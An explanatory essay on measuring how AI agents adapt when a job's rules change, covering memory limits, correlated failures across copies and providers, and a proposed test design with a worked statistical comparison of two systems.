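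If intelligence and adaptability go together however an AI system is trained, a high score would be good evidence that the system can handle a change its developers never considered. If the link depends on training, a high score would be good evidence only for the kinds of change the developers had trained for. Singh and colleagues' training experiment seems to fit the second possibility better, because practice on ordinary computer tasks hardly helped with altered ones. But it involved one small model, and larger ones may generalize better.

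Benchmark scores are therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist from systems that differ widely. They are much less useful for choosing among the shortlisted systems, because the range of scores is narrower. Scores also bunch together near 100 percent, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that records of how models solved tasks can still help at that point. Comparing pairs of correct solutions predicted the capabilities of 16 models better than a baseline did, while simple features such as answer length did not.

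### What a clerk can do that a deployed agent cannot

A clerk who works out a new rule on Monday still knows it on Tuesday. A deployed model usually can't learn this way because its parameters stay fixed after training. Anything it picks up about a new rule must be in its context (the text it can read at that moment), in a memory that the harness stores, or in the harness itself. If the session ends and the harness has saved nothing, the agent goes back to the old rule. Restarting can also help, since it removes a bad habit that existed only in the context.

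This difference changes what makes a task hard. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the participant opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Language models have no memory between turns, so the researchers gave them a full record of past moves. People scored about .98 out of 1 when they also had this record, so their difficulty without it was mainly in remembering. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version despite having the record, because they had trouble using information that was already in front of them.

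The kind of information the harness stores therefore matters as much as the amount. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn from experience in unfamiliar games, describes a prompt that led agents to turn incomplete evidence into a definite rule. The paper suggests linking each stored rule to the events behind it, so that an agent can recheck the rule when new feedback arrives. Changing the layout or the characters but not the rules also slowed the agents' learning in some cases, though an experienced clerk would probably hardly notice such a change.

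Agents may also miss changes that people would notice. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared people and language models on repeated choices with uncertain rewards. After a rare outcome, people became more likely to change their choice, even when that outcome was good. None of the models did this. The habit looks irrational while the task stays the same, but it could be useful when an odd result is the first sign of a new rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), which changes a rule mid-experiment without telling the agent, explains that such changes are hard to notice because the agent has to give up both the old rule and its assumption that there is one stable rule.

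Wang and colleagues also found that some models do little checking after the hidden rule changes. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one of its earlier test cases per session on average and scored 10 out of 100 for identifying what had changed. Gemini-3.8-Flash repeated about ten and scored 64. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated 16 and scored 45, so repeating old tests does not guarantee that a model will interpret the results correctly.

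Copies of one agent also vary less than a group of workers. In an office of 500 clerks, some will notice a new rule early and tell the others, but 500 copies of an agent that share the same parameters and harness have the same weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites a formal argument that when several institutions use the same model to classify cases, its errors are perfectly correlated across them.

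The same agent can perform differently from run to run because its outputs are partly random. Ye ran each model 16 times, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs split into two groups. In some, the model settled early on tools that worked and kept using them, while in others it kept using tools that failed. Its average completion rate therefore combines very good and very bad sessions.

Buying a second system from another company only partly solves the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results depend on what one counts as chance, since two models may agree because some questions are harder than others. The reason doesn't matter to a company that wants a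 backup, because a backup that fails on the same cases can't help with them.

### Obsolete routines, overconfidence and spare capacity

AI systems, like people, plausibly keep using routines that have become obsolete. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested people and models on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. People made more random errors than errors from applying the old rule, while every model except DeepSeek made more errors from applying the old rule. In *Learn2Play Bench*, agents also reused previously successful strategies more often than people did. This is probably because a context or memory full of examples of the old answer makes a model more likely to repeat it. Experimenters can test this directly by deleting those examples, which they can't do with a person's memory.

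However, there is no good evidence that better AI systems lose more performance when a task changes, as the fragile-skill argument would predict. In Singh and colleagues' tests, better systems tended, if anything, to lose less.

An AI agent that keeps using a failing method behaves like an overconfident clerk, but there are simpler explanations than overconfidence. The agent may give a few failures little weight against a long record of successes, or its instructions may not prompt it to check whether the method still works. The second possibility would explain why an added instruction helped two of Ye's models so much. An experimenter could look for a closer parallel with people by varying how long the old rule works before it changes. If agents switch later after a longer run of successes, then past success has a similar effect on them as on people, whatever the cause.

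An AI agent's spare capacity also mostly just resembles a person's. Unlike a person's working memory, an agent's context can hold the whole record of a session, and buyers can partly control how much the agent reasons by paying for more. More reasoning or testing doesn't reliably help. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, models did better on a written multiple-choice version of Raven's matrices when the researchers turned their reasoning off. In Wang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried the most test cases (113 per session on average), but Gemini-3.8-Flash made the best decisions with 88.

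### A task-change test for agents

The insurance company can test an agent more thoroughly than it can test its trainees, because it can easily copy the agent in the middle of a day's work and give one copy the old rule and the other the new one. The company could model this test on Ye's experiment and proceed as follows.

1. It chooses the complete system it intends to use, including the model, effort setting, tools, memory and instructions, and keeps all of them the same throughout the test.
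2. It writes about 40 changes that could plausibly happen in the job. Some reverse a decision rule, some add details to each claim, some rename a field, and some make a tool return wrong results that look normal. It keeps them private so that no developer can train on them.
3. The agent handles ordinary claims, with the feedback it would get in use, until its results settle. The company then saves the session.
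4. The company continues the saved session in two copies. In one, the change happens without warning. The other is the control group, which handles the same number of claims under the old rule.
5. A third copy of the agent starts with no history and works under the new rule from the beginning. This is the comparison that the tank game lacked.
6. The company repeats all of this several times for each change, because a single session may go unusually well or badly.

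The company should report four results separately, because a single score would hide the kind of difference that separated Ana from Ben. The first is the level of performance after the change. The second is the loss at the change, measured here as the gap between the changed copy and the control group. The control group is a better baseline than the last score or the projected learning line because it shows what would have happened without the change. The third is recovery, the number of claims the agent needs to match the control group again or to reach the company's minimum standard. The fourth is whether that recovery lasts into a new session.

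The fourth result is detection, which is harder to measure without giving the change away. Wang and colleagues asked models to describe the rule just before it changed and again at the end, and left the answers out of the text the models saw later. The company should ask the control group the same questions, because otherwise an agent that always reports a change would get a perfect score. Howe's measure of noticing had a similar weakness.

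Comparing the groups also helps explain a failure. If the copy whose rule changed does worse than the copy that started under the new rule, its earlier experience is hurting its performance, and clearing or reorganizing its memory may help. If both do equally badly, the new task is too hard for the system. If the system notices the change but doesn't recover, better alerts will probably not be enough.

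### Choosing between a higher level and a smaller fall

Suppose the company tests two systems, and the control groups' results stay the same. System A's accuracy on claims falls from 95 to 85 percent, and system B's falls from 60 to 45 percent.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims right, without and with the change | 95% → 85% | 60% → 45% |
| Loss in percentage points | 10 | 15 |
| Failures per 1,000 claims | 50 → 150 | 400 → 550 |
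| Odds of success | 19 → 5.7 | 1.5 → 0.82 |
| Loss in log-odds | 1.21 | 0.61 |

B loses more in points, but A loses more in log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. A's log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.73, and B's from 0.41 to −0.20.

Log-odds are useful because a percentage can't rise above 100, which makes differences between systems look smaller near the top. Epoch AI treats the score on each benchmark as an S-shaped (logistic) curve that rises with a model's general capability. On such a curve, A's drop from 95 to 85 percent reflects a larger loss of capability than B's drop from 60 to 45. If B had lost as much in log-odds as A, its success rate would have fallen to about 31 percent. This suggests that A depended more on the old rule.

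A buyer who needs a high level of performance should choose A, because it gets 40 more claims in every 100 right than B after the change. The size of A's loss, on either scale, doesn't affect this choice.

A buyer who needs the fall in performance to be tolerable has to decide what would make it intolerable. If each failed claim costs the company money, A is again the better choice, because the change adds 100 failures per 1,000 claims with A and 150 with B. If a team of reviewers corrects the failures, the increase relative to normal matters too. A team that can handle only twice its normal workload would cope with B's rise of a little over a third, but not with the tripling of A's failures. The sensible response is still to hire more reviewers for A, because a team large enough for B's ordinary 400 failures could easily handle A's 150.

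On these figures, B is preferable only if the buyer pays a penalty for the relative increase in the failure rate itself, for example under a contract that forbids the rate from doubling. If the buyer can't tolerate a fall of more than five points, neither system is acceptable.

The test shows much more clearly which system does better after the change than which one loses less. With 100 independent claims for each system in each condition, the 40-point gap after the change has a margin of error of about 12 points. The five-point difference between their losses has a margin of about 16, so the true difference could easily be zero or favor B. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 40-point gap after the change, the company needs about 20 claims per system, but for the same chance of detecting a five-point difference in loss, it needs about 2,100 per system in each condition.

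Those numbers hold only if the results are independent, but several runs of the same change tend to succeed or fail together. If the company runs each of its 40 changes ten times, and results for the same change correlate at .30, the 400 runs give about as much information as 108 independent runs. Testing more kinds of change is therefore usually better than repeating the same few.

The company should also look at the results for each change separately. An average accuracy of 85 percent could mean that A gets about one claim in seven wrong after every kind of change, or that every copy of A fails completely after a few kinds and works almost perfectly after the rest. Reviewers can deal with scattered errors, but if every copy fails at once, the company needs another way to handle its claims.

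B might still be useful as that backup. If the two systems fail independently, B would get 45 percent of A's failed claims right, and the share that both get wrong would be about 8 percent. If they fail on the same claims, B would add nothing. The company can check this by testing both systems on the same changes and counting the claims that both get wrong.
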